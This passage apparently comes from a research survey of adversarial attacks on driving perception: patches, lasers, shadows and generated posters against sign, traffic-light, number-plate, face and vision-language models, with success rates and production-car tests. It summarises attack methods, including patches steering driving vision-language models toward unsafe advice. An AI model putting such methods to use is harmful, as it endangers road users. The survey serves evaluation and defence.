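YOLOv8 was also a weak detector without an attack, with an mAP of 64.9. If a detector scores many signs just above the threshold, a slight disturbance will make it miss them. Weak detection can't be the whole explanation, because Faster R-CNN, with an mAP of 90.76, lost signs almost as quickly in dim light. In bright light, however, it kept 44% of its signs, compared with 15% for YOLOv8. Its higher accuracy may have made it more robust, but it also had a different design and different training data.

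In the moving-car tests, the detector may have missed an unknown share of the hidden signs even without the pattern. Zimmer and colleagues had to place the camera further away for the hiding tests because the detector was trained mostly on images of small, distant signs and had trouble finding signs close up. They do not report how often the detector missed the sign on the same drive without the pattern.

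The most important gap is that Zimmer and colleagues reported no attack on a single-class detector. In their two-stage experiments, they attacked only the classifier, using sign images that were already cropped. The detectors they did attack assign sign classes themselves, so their results on hiding signs come from a different kind of system than a two-stage pipeline.

The single-class detector would process a patterned real sign before the classifier did. If a pattern meant to turn a 100 km/h limit into a 30 also made the detector miss the sign, the classifier would never receive a crop. That would defeat an attacker who wanted the car to brake, but not one who only wanted it to ignore the real limit. Success rates on ready-made crops cannot distinguish these outcomes and may overstate how often a complete pipeline would report the attacker's chosen label.

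### Other attacks, and the models that faced them

Researchers have tried many other ways of altering signs, but they have rarely tested the same alteration on both kinds of model.

| Attack | What it changes | Attacker's goal | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow (2022) | Brightness inside a triangle | Any wrong label | Classifiers |
| Infrared laser (2024) | One large spot of invisible light | Any failure | Sign-recognition models |
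| Infrared display (2026) | A circular pattern of invisible light | Any wrong label | Classifiers |
| Edge patch (2025) | A narrow ring along the sign's outline | Any wrong label | Classifiers |
| Snowball (2025) | A large, plainly visible white patch | Any wrong label | One classifier |
| Generated appearance (2025) | A new object that is not a sign | Appearing | Joint detectors |

**Shadows.** The shadow attack changes only brightness. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened a triangular area of each sign and searched for the three corners that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label. In a collection of ordinary photographs, shaded areas had on average 43% of the lightness of unshaded ones. Shadows of that strength fooled the LISA classifier in 98.23% of cases and the GTSRB classifier in 90.47%. Fainter shadows, which left 70% of the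 lightness, fooled them in 72.71% and 66.73% of cases, respectively. With real shadows and a moving camera, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

These numbers and the average query counts of 91 and 127 resemble those for untargeted infrared patterns. But a triangle has only three corners to move, and Zhong and colleagues found it difficult to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label with so little freedom. They instead accepted whichever wrong label the search produced and then made that label more stable. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extends the attack to Google Street View photographs, again targeting the LISA classifier.

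According to Zimmer and colleagues, the laser spot used in earlier infrared attacks can lower a model's confidence in the correct label but offers too few variations to produce a chosen label. Their own pattern can make a model label a stop sign as a particular speed limit because its squares have hundreds of possible positions. Kühr and colleagues use a rotating display, which is also more adjustable than a laser spot. It works only if the camera's exposure lasts for at least one full rotation, which restricts the attack to dusk and night.

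Some of the classifiers tested with the display attack do nearly the same task as a single-class sign detector, although they work on a close crop and don't have to find the sign. Kühr and colleagues tested general image classifiers as well as models trained on traffic signs. The general classifiers have a single "street sign" class among classes for many other kinds of object, and the simulation that chooses the display's position counts any top label other than "street sign" as an error.

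**Edge patches.** An attack can also leave the numeral or symbol untouched. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put a narrow ring along the edge of Chinese traffic signs, where drivers pay less attention. The ring covered less than 10% of the image on average and imitated the surrounding colours and texture. A neural network trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct class generated a ring for each sign.

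At its best point in training, the attack fooled four classifiers in 80% to 92% of cases. Ji and colleagues then printed signs altered to fool one of them, GTSRB-CNN, and photographed the prints from up to 1.5 metres away. The prints fooled GTSRB-CNN in 78.3% of cases and the other three classifiers in 43.3% to 51.7%. Success declined with distance, but the prints were the size of a sheet of paper, so a full-size sign might still work from further away.

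These results complicate the argument that classifiers are fragile because speed limits differ only in their digits. The label changed even though the digits stayed intact, so the classifiers must also have relied on the border. A sign detector probably relies on the border too. An edge patch might therefore hide a sign or shift its box, or it might have no effect on the detector, but Ji and colleagues tested only classifiers, on cropped images.

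Large, visible changes that rarely confuse a driver, such as snow on a sign, can fool a classifier. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2025) placed computer-generated snowballs on Street View photographs of five American signs. For each of nine snowballs, a search found the position that made the LISA classifier most confident in a wrong label. The classifier misread 43 of the 45 altered images. It labelled the merge sign "pedestrian crossing" every time, with more than 96% confidence, and labelled the stop sign "speed limit 25" in five of nine cases.

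The experiment shows that an alteration need not be subtle if people know how to ignore it. But it covers only five photographs and one small network, and Etim and Szefer added the snow digitally. They report only the best position for each snowball, so their results do not show how often randomly landing snow would cause an error. They also do not test whether a detector would still find a sign with a large white patch on it.

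### Generated objects that detectors take for signs

Ma and colleagues attacked joint detectors with the opposite goal. Their method, DiffSign, produces pictures that a detector classifies as a particular traffic sign but most people do not recognise as one.

DiffSign generates images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. The description keeps some features of the sign and replaces others, for instance by putting a ghost where the word "STOP" would be. DiffSign then adjusts the starting noise and part of the text guidance to reduce two penalties. The first is high when the detector's score for the chosen sign falls below its threshold. The second, which keeps the real lettering from reappearing, is high when the image does not match the replacement features.

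Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away. Overall, YOLOv5 detected the chosen sign in 83.3% of frames. For the fake 5 km/h limit, the rate stayed between 96.6% and 98.8% in sunshine, under cloud and at night. For the fake stop sign, it fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

The posters also worked on models that DiffSign had not used. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, YOLOv4 detected the fake stop sign in 64% of frames, YOLOv11 in 81%, the detection transformer DETR in 99% and Faster R-CNN in 100%. An older method that adjusts individual pixels transferred far less well to other models. In simulation, it succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for, but in at most 20.4% on any of seven others. But in the same simulation, DiffSign fooled DETR in only 42% of cases.

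In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the generated pictures showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary one. Ma and colleagues then compared people with the detector more closely by generating pictures that lacked one feature at a time.

| Feature removed from the stop sign | People who recognised a stop sign | Pictures that the detector reported as a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
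| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Lettering | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

People relied most on the lettering, while the detector was barely affected by losing the lettering and did worst when the shape was lost. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three pictures for each version, but they fit the idea that a detector responds mainly to outline and colour. Such a detector would probably still find a sign with altered digits, but it would also accept many objects that merely resemble signs.

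In a two-stage pipeline, the classifier might have rejected some of these fake signs, but it is unclear how many because Ma and colleagues did not test a separate classifier. Their attack also fooled production cars, but success against a car depends on more than the model that reads the sign.

### Do results on small sign networks hold for modern classifiers?

Many attacks on classifiers target the same two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, asked whether these networks are unusually easy to fool. They trained both on American and on German signs, along with a third network designed for traffic signs and five general-purpose networks, including ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Without an attack, every network was at least 99% accurate on the American signs and at least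 96% accurate on the German ones.

The team then tried to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, and vice versa. One version of the attack resembled dirt or graffiti, and the other allowed conspicuous colours. LISA-CNN was the easiest to fool. The three sign networks classified an American stop sign with the graffiti-like pattern as "speed limit 45" with 80% to 95% confidence. ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet did so with only 31% to 47% confidence, and MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions. With conspicuous colours, ResNet18 and DenseNet misclassified the sign with about 90% confidence.

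Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the usual sign networks are much more vulnerable than general-purpose ones. They report only one prediction for each combination of network, sign and attack, which is weak evidence for ranking eight designs. They tested printed stop signs on only the three sign networks, and those results varied as much with the training data as with the design.

| Network | Trained on | Graffiti-like pattern | Conspicuous pattern |
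|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | German signs | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American signs | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German signs | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Third sign network | American signs | 0% | 0% |
| Third sign network | German signs | 0% | 100% |

The percentages give the share of video frames in which the network output the attacker's label. They exclude other wrong labels, so a low percentage does not mean that the network classified the sign correctly. For LISA-CNN, the share was 100% when the network was trained on American signs and below 2% when it was trained on German signs. An attack that works on the usual combination of LISA-CNN and American signs may therefore be weak evidence about sign classifiers in general.

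Other attacks fooled general-purpose networks just as easily. Zimmer and colleagues ran their untargeted infrared attack on ResNet-50 and on two newer and much larger designs, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. It succeeded in about 97% of cases on each, slightly more often than on the small GTSRB network. Ji and colleagues' edge patches fooled MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 more often than they fooled GTSRB-CNN. GTSRB-CNN was also the hardest of their four networks to fool with patches made for another model.

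The attacker's goal may explain part of the disagreement. Pavlitska and colleagues required attacks to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted in the infrared and edge-patch tests. The type of alteration probably matters too, since a pattern of infrared light can cover the whole sign.

A small recent test also suggests that newer designs offer no reliable protection. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes printed patches, made with the RP2 method, that covered about 19% of a real speed limit sign. Two ResNets and two vision transformers, all without special defences, each classified photographs taken from four distances and were right in only 6 of 16 cases. The attackers built the patches using other models, so direct access to these four might have caused even more errors.

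These studies show that an attack's success rate on LISA-CNN should not be treated as a measure of how vulnerable the whole classification stage is, but they do not show that modern classifiers are safe.

### A comparison that could answer the question

Researchers would need to attack both stages within the same pipeline to compare them fairly. They could train a single-class detector and a separate classifier on the same street scenes, using several network designs for each so that the result does not depend on one weak network. The detector's threshold should allow a fixed, realistic number of false detections, because a strict threshold makes it look easy to hide a sign from the detector.

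Each sign would then appear in five conditions, with the same viewpoints and lighting:

- no pattern;
- a random pattern;
- a pattern optimised to make the detector miss the sign;
- a pattern optimised to make the classifier choose any wrong label;
- a pattern optimised to make the whole pipeline fail in either way.

All the patterns should cover the same area and be tested at the same strengths, and the attacker should have the same access to both models and the same number of queries. Testing several strengths would show how strong a pattern must be to hide half the signs from the detector, and how strong it must be to make the classifier misread half of them. It would also avoid the problem in the infrared study, where almost every attack succeeded in dim light. The random pattern would show how much of the damage comes from any disturbance of the image, and the clean sign would show how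 many errors occur without an attack.

For every image, researchers should record whether the detector found the sign, how well its box fitted and which label the classifier gave. They should also run the classifier on a manual crop of the same sign. If it labels the manual crop correctly but mislabels the detector's crop, the detector's box caused the error. Manual crops also show how the classifier would have done on signs the detector missed, which may be the hardest ones.

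The product formula for a pipeline then allows the damage to be divided between the stages. Let F be the share of signs that the detector finds and C the share of those that the classifier names correctly. The subscript 0 stands for clean signs and a for attacked ones:

ln( F₀C₀ ÷ FₐCₐ ) = ln( F₀ ÷ Fₐ ) + ln( C₀ ÷ Cₐ )

The left side measures the pipeline's total loss, and the two terms on the right give the parts due to missed signs and wrong labels. Suppose a hypothetical attack lowers F from 0.98 to 0.49 and C from 0.95 to 0.76. The two terms are then about 0.69 and 0.22, so missed signs account for roughly three quarters of the loss. This split is only as accurate as the measurement of C, which is why the hand-drawn crops are needed.

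Targeted misreading should be tested separately from untargeted misreading. It is harder to achieve, and it has no equivalent for a detector with only one class. Combining the two would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

Finally, the sample size should be the number of different signs and patterns, not the number of video frames. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' drives, the attack succeeded in 162 of 163 frames (99.4%). But neighbouring frames show the same sign under nearly the same conditions, so these frames are far weaker evidence than 163 separate signs would be.

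## Traffic lights, number plates, faces and signs read by language models

Vision systems locate and then identify many objects besides traffic signs. If identification also fails before detection for these other objects, the two-stage design is probably the cause. If the stage that fails first varies by task, other factors must matter more, such as the number of possible labels or the kind of attack.

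| Task | What the system locates | What it identifies | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | The light | Its colour | A handful |
| Number plates | The plate | Its characters | About 78 billion strings of seven letters or digits |
| Faces | The face | Whose it is | Everyone in a database, or nobody |
| Scenes read by a vision-language model | Often nothing separately | The sign, the scene or the safest action | A list of classes, or any text |

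A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words.

### Traffic lights

*Fooling Perception via Location* (Tang, Shen and Chen, 2021) describes how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, reads traffic lights. Apollo first looks up the light's position on a detailed map and works out where the light should appear in the camera image. A detector then searches a region around that point, and a separate classifier labels the light red, yellow, green or black. The "black" label is used when the light is off or when no colour scores high enough.

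The laser attack in *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) allows the most direct comparison of the two stages. Most digital cameras expose an image row by row, so a short laser pulse into the lens colours only some of the rows and leaves a stripe across the picture. If the stripe falls on the traffic light, a green laser can make a red light look green, and a red laser can make a green light look red.

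The colour change works only if the detector still finds the light. In tests with a YOLOv4 detector, a stripe covering the whole light barely lowered the detector's confidence, but one covering only part of the light lowered it a great deal. Yan and colleagues think this happened because the partial stripe broke up the light's outline, so they made the stripe somewhat taller than the light.

They then attacked a real traffic light through five cameras, with 120 combinations of distance, position and orientation for each colour. They sent the pictures to Apollo and to a second system that finds and classifies lights in one step. The table gives averages over the five cameras.

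| System | True colour | Read as the opposite colour | Light not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Red | 20.3% | 32.7% |
| Apollo | Green | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| One-step system | Red | 20.8% | 48.0% |
| One-step system | Green | 65.9% | 32.7% |

Both systems missed red lights more often than they read them as green. For green lights, reading them as red was more common than missing them.

The product formula for a pipeline roughly divides Apollo's errors between detection and classification. Apollo found about 67% of the red lights and misread about 30% of those as green. It found about 64% of the green lights and misread about 66% of those as red. If we assume it would have read every light correctly without the laser and made no other colour errors, missed lights account for just over half of the loss on red lights and about 30% of the loss on green ones.

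Yan and colleagues had chosen the stripe to leave detection intact, so the misses were a side effect. An attacker who wanted to hide the light could simply overexpose the picture, so the table probably understates how easily a laser can defeat the detector. But the table does not show how many lights the systems would have missed without the laser, and some cameras had a wide field of view, which made the light small and harder to recognise.

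Which stage failed more often also depended on the camera. With a phone camera, Apollo missed 73% of the red lights and read 4% as green. With a sensor reportedly used in Tesla cars, it missed 22% and read 32% as green. With that sensor, colour errors became rarer and misses more common as the light moved further away. The difference in the attack's success between red and green lights was also inconsistent. When a person aimed the laser by hand at a moving car, the attack turned red to green in 16 of 38 trials and green to red in only 9 of 50.

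A later attack aimed a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera. Older lights have a mirror behind each bulb, which scatters the laser light and makes an unlit lamp appear to be on. In a test with a slowly moving camera, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, made a classifier misread green lights in 100% of cases and red lights in 86%. In the laboratory, a green laser made Apollo's classifier read red as green, but no laser did so with the classifier from Autoware, another open-source driving system. The laser does not change the light's housing, so a detector might well still find the light, but the study tested only the colour classifiers.

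More recent work uses printed patches. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb et al., 2025) placed a patch below the traffic light and optimised it to make YOLO detectors classify red lights as green. These detectors predict boxes and labels together, so the patch had to change the label without disturbing the box. It often did so on stored images, most easily on a dataset with 4 classes. On two datasets with 7 and 16 classes, the detectors missed some lights and detected nonexistent ones on the patch.

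The attack was harder to control outdoors. Pavlitska and colleagues tested two printed patches on a portable traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. They optimised one with an extra term that rewarded a correctly placed box. On stored images, this patch made the detector label red lights as green, but in front of a real camera it only made the detector miss the red light. As with the stop signs meant to look like people or sports balls, an attempt to change the label hid the object instead. The paper shows examples of these effects but doesn't report how often each one occurs.

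Some studies combine the two kinds of error in a single figure. Pavlitska and colleagues report that a missed light, a misplaced box and a wrong colour all counted as successes in a 2024 attack on Apollo's traffic-light pipeline. *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) reports one success rate, 37.4%, for attacks on both signs and lights with no defence in place.

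A system can also report the wrong colour when its detector and classifier both work properly. Tang and colleagues fed Apollo a false satellite position in a simulator. Apollo searched the wrong part of the image, found a green light at the next intersection and drove through the red light in front of it. At the attack's most effective setting, this happened in all five runs. With a larger position error, the search region contained no light, and the car stopped. Both failures came from searching the wrong region, but someone counting wrong colours would have attributed the first to the classifier.

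### Number plates

A number-plate reader has to get every character right. Suppose it reads each of seven characters correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent:

P(whole plate correct) = 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87

The system then gets only 2% of characters wrong but misreads about 13% of plates. Even if it read 99.5% of characters correctly, it would misread more than 3% of plates.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because dirt or blur usually affects several characters on the same plate. At 98% accuracy per character, the share of seven-character plates read correctly can range from 86%, if no plate has more than one error, to 98%, if every misread plate has all seven characters wrong. *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks* (2023) describes attacks on images of single characters from Nepali plates. Such results need to be converted from per-character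 to per-plate accuracy before they apply to whole plates.

If an attacker will accept any wrong reading of a seven-character plate, the plate's margin is the smallest of its character margins. The attacker only needs to change how the most easily confused character is read, perhaps an 8 that resembles a B.

Making the system read a particular false number is much harder than making it misread the plate in any way. Suppose an attack on a seven-character plate tries to change two characters. Each of the two changes as intended half the time and is otherwise read correctly, and each of the other five is read correctly 90% of the time. If these outcomes are independent, the system reports the chosen number in about 15% of cases (0.5² × 0.9⁵) and misreads the plate in about 85%.

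Errors in ordinary text are easier to correct than errors in number plates. In *Towards Irreversible Attack*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) note that earlier attacks on text readers changed only a few characters, which a dictionary or language model could easily correct. A dictionary is little help with a number plate, because a misread plate may match another car's valid number.

The detector makes only one decision per plate, so its errors do not multiply in this way. But a badly placed box does more damage to plate reading than to sign reading. A box that is shifted sideways by a third of the plate's width can still count as correct, even though the crop loses about two of the seven characters.

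Researchers have attacked each stage separately. *RoLMA* (2019) used spots of light on the plate to fool the reading stage of HyperLPR, an open-source system. Its untargeted attacks succeeded in 97.3% of cases and its targeted attacks in 89.15%, while about 94% of the people in a survey could still read the plates. The targeted rate is well above the 15% I invented, so that figure is not an upper limit for a strong attack.

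In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) attacked the number plate detector by altering only the plate. While optimising the attack, they used a neural network to simulate how printing and rephotographing change an image. The altered plates still fooled an SSD detector after being printed and photographed with a phone, but the team did not mount one on a car. They also describe an earlier attack in which specially made metal objects fooled an SSD plate detector and also worked on other detectors and commercial services.

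Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, attacked both stages of a number-plate pipeline at once with a printed border around an unaltered plate. The target, fast-alpr, uses a YOLO detector to find the plate and a separate network to read the crop. They list six earlier attacks on number-plate systems, five on the reader and one on the detector.

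The border first has to get into that crop. Kalidasu and Ganapathy therefore optimised it to reduce:

detection loss = −IoU(detected box, outline of the border) ÷ detection confidence

The detector's loss falls when the box fits the whole border, when the detection confidence drops, or both. The larger box includes the pattern in the image passed to the reader, where a second loss pushes the output towards a false number. The two effects on the detector can conflict, because if the confidence drops so far that the system misses the plate, the pattern never reaches the reader.

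Under the best conditions, the border reduced the rate of correct readings by 60%, which would take a system from reading half of all plates correctly to reading a fifth. In 18% of cases, the system reported the attacker's chosen number, which differed from the real one in two characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured the fall in correct readings because the system often failed to detect plates even without the border. The 60% therefore combines missed plates with misread ones and does not show which stage was weaker.

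The same training method could separate the two stages, with one border optimised only against the detector and another only against the reader.

### Faces

A face-recognition system finds a face, crops it and turns the crop into a list of numbers called an embedding. It compares this embedding with those of known people and reports the closest match, or no match if none is similar enough.

Identification gets harder as the database grows, while finding the face does not. Suppose the chance of wrongly matching a stranger to any one person is one in a million, and these errors are independent. A search through 100,000 people would then produce at least one false match about 10% of the time:

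1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

An attacker may want to pass for someone else or just to avoid recognition. Avoiding recognition only requires pushing the similarity to their own stored embedding below the threshold. The argument that hiding from a detector is easy because it only requires lowering a score therefore also applies to the identification stage.

The best-known early attack on face recognition comes from *Accessorize to a Crime* by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), who misled recognition systems with printed patterns on eyeglass frames. According to Purnekar and colleagues, the design penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring areas, much like the later stickers for stop signs. Sharif and colleagues also reported that similar techniques could help a person avoid face detection. Another team put adversarial stickers on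 hats to fool ArcFace, a widely used recognition model.

Both stages are therefore vulnerable to attack, but these results do not show which is more vulnerable. Glasses and hats leave most of the face visible, so a detector may well find a face that the recogniser then misidentifies. To test this, researchers would need to attack a complete system and count missed faces and wrong identities separately.

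### Vision-language models as sign readers

Some vision-language models work much like ordinary classifiers. In its usual form, the model CLIP converts both the image and a written description of each class into embeddings. It then chooses the description closest to the image:

label = the class k with the highest cos( f(x), g(tₖ) )

Here f is the image encoder, g is the text encoder, and tₖ is the description of class k. The difference between the two highest similarities is again a margin. Describing the classes in words does not stop an attacker from changing the image x until another description is closer.

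Zhao and colleagues compared vision-language models with ordinary and self-supervised image networks on their benchmark of 454 sign classes. CLIP did well on rare signs and on signs from datasets left out of its training. They also tested blurred and otherwise unclear images, but not adversarial attacks. The benchmark uses cropped signs, so it does not test whether models can locate signs in a full scene.

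Studies that attack vision-language models in driving usually evaluate the model's advice or its description of the scene. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) put adversarial patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in a driving simulator. At a crossing, the patch was meant to make the model advise against braking for a pedestrian, and on a motorway, to make it advise turning towards a barrier.

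Each patch was designed for one of three driving models and also tested on the other two. The transfer rate, which is a patch's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the original one, ranged from 73% to 91%. The patches steered the output of the model they were designed for in 78.5% to 89.1% of video frames, and the output of another model in 64.7% to 79.4%.

These are high rates for an attacker who does not know which model a car uses, but they don't show where the failure began. If a model outputs "maintain speed" at the crossing, it may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have detected them and still produced bad advice. The test was also quite different from putting a sticker on the object itself, because the patch was not on the pedestrian or on a sign.

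In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered stored driving videos. Their attack uses a YOLO detector to choose which parts of a frame to change, then disrupts the similarity between successive frames where something is moving. They optimised the changes on one model and tested them on three others.

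| Model | Success on BDD100K videos | Success on nuScenes videos |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins, a model for driving | 46.2% | 47.1% |

An attack counts as a success here if the model's new description shares few enough words with the old one. This is a weak test of whether the new description is wrong. "The car should slow down" and "the vehicle should reduce speed" share two of their eight distinct words, an overlap of 25%, but give the same advice. Some of the counted successes may therefore be harmless rewording.

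Dolphins was the most resistant of the three models to the altered videos in one study, but the most vulnerable in the simulator study to patches made for other models. The studies compared it with different models and measured different outcomes, so neither result establishes how robust it is.

Attackers can also use text in the scene. A vision-language model can take text anywhere in the picture into account, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of signs cannot follow a written instruction. Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe one earlier attack that generates misleading text for road scenes and another that combines altered image regions with patches of deceptive text. They give no success rates for either attack.

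ADVEDM is an attack that makes a model add or leave out a chosen object while the rest of its description stays the same. It comes closest to the appearing and hiding attacks on detectors, although leaving an object out of a description is different from failing to draw a box around it. A fair test of locating would have the model mark each sign's position before naming it, and would score the two answers separately.

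### Is the order the same as for signs?

Traffic lights are the only one of these tasks with figures for both stages under the same attack, and neither stage consistently fails more often. Missed lights outnumbered colour errors for red lights, the reverse was true for green ones, and a different camera could change the order. This fits the idea that sign classifiers suffer from having many similar labels, because traffic-light colours are few and easy to tell apart. The colour classifier was still vulnerable, because a coloured laser changes the feature it relies on. Apollo misclassified the colour of about two thirds of the green lights it detected.

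Number plates offer the strongest theoretical reason to expect identification to fail before detection, since one wrong character makes the reading wrong. Most of the attacks that Kalidasu and Ganapathy list targeted the plate reader, but this reflects what researchers chose to study, and the detectors they attacked failed too. The face attacks described here do not provide comparable measurements of the two stages, and the driving studies of vision-language models do not test detection separately.

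The traffic-light results show that the second stage does not always fail first. They do not settle whether identification is usually weaker in systems with many similar labels, and number plates would be a good test of that.

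## Do errors at one stage reach the vehicle's decision?

Most of the success rates cited so far measure errors in single frames or crops. But a driver acts on what the dashboard shows after a sign has been in the camera's view for several seconds. Some researchers therefore argue that neither stage can be evaluated separately from the whole vehicle.

Two early papers argued that errors in detecting stop signs may not change the vehicle's decision. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reported that an altered stop sign was still recognized in most frames as the camera approached, so a car's controller would usually make the right decision. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) added that self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs anyway, since some signs are absent and detectors overlook some ordinary ones.

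Later work examined the software that follows the detector, such as the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that, with common tracker settings, an attacker had to fool the detector in at least 60 consecutive frames to make the tracker drop a stop sign. If frames were independent, an attack that works in 98% of them would achieve this only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested stop-sign hiding attacks in a full driving system and found that none caused a traffic violation or any other system-level effect. They attributed this to attack designs based on unrealistic sign sizes and without a model of how the car moves or how its software reacts.

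### Three published attacks on four production cars

The main evidence comes from a later study by many of the same researchers. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not disclose the exact models but say that all four are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car, C1, recognises stop signs but not speed limit signs, C2 recognises both, and C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs. The targets were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

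Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks and chose the three that had already transferred between models in physical tests:

- RP2, the sticker method, in its version for detectors.
- SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which manipulates a detector's hidden layers as well as its output. Its authors reported that it worked from 1 to 25 metres away and transferred to four other models.
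- FTE, the hiding attack that Jia and colleagues had tested on Chinese road signs.

None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. Under the original test conditions, their versions of RP2 and FTE came within three points of the published success rates, and their version of SIB exceeded its published rate by 24 points. They made each pattern once with YOLOv5 and once with Faster R-CNN, as stand-ins for the cars' unknown software. They tested five pairings of car and sign with each of the three attacks and two stand-in models, for a total of 30 combinations, and tried each combination three times.

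The tests took place in bright sunshine on the empty roof of a car park. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
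|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. RP2's success was unexpected, because the original attack had transferred in fewer than a fifth of cases. For this one function, a recent production car was easier to fool than the research models. But C2 still read every altered speed limit sign.

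FTE's failure also contrasts with Jia and colleagues' own test of the attack, in which a 2021 car did not display the correct limit after passing an altered 40 km/h sign. According to Wang and colleagues, Jia's team made only one attempt per attack. Jia's team could not tell whether the car had missed the sign or misread it, because they saw only the dashboard.

Three runs are few for any single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of cases. The overall result is firmer because 84 of the 90 runs failed. Wang and colleagues' estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too high, because it counts all sales of all five brands on the list. The team tested only one model from each of four brands.

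The comparison between 6.67% and 51.6% also mixes two measures. The original papers averaged success over frames, while the car tests counted whole drives.

### Cars that keep a sign in memory

To find out what happens between the camera frame and the dashboard display, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where it had been.

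Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed where the sign had been, and C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit just after passing that point. This happened in every run, even when the sign had been visible for one second and the car then waited a minute. An ordinary tracker usually drops a lost object within three seconds.

Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. The car stores the sign's type and position and clears them when it passes that position, however long that takes. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must prevent every detection that lasts long enough to be stored, but needs only one such detection to make a false sign appear.

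Memory does not explain all the results, however, and Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as one potential major factor. All six attacks on C1 failed, even though it dropped the sign from its memory within 20 seconds. The attacks may have failed to transfer to C1, or a shorter memory may have been enough to defeat them. The only attacks that succeeded on any car were two patterns tested on C2, which did keep stop signs in memory. Those patterns must have suppressed the stop sign for nearly the whole approach.

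### From success per frame to success per drive

The effect of memory can be calculated. Let d be the distance at which the car can normally detect the sign, v its speed and t the viewing time it needs to store a sign. The approach then contains m segments, each long enough for one chance to store the sign:

m = d ÷ (v × t)

Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in segment i. A hiding attack has to succeed in all the segments, so if they are independent, its chances multiply:

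P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment:

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the success rate is the same in every segment, say x, these become:

hiding: xᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of drives, and appearing succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9%. With two segments, the figures are 25% and 75%. At equal success rates per segment, appearing is never harder than hiding, because an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one.

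An attack's success rate averaged over frames can be very misleading. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always works in one half of the vehicle's approach and never in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack.

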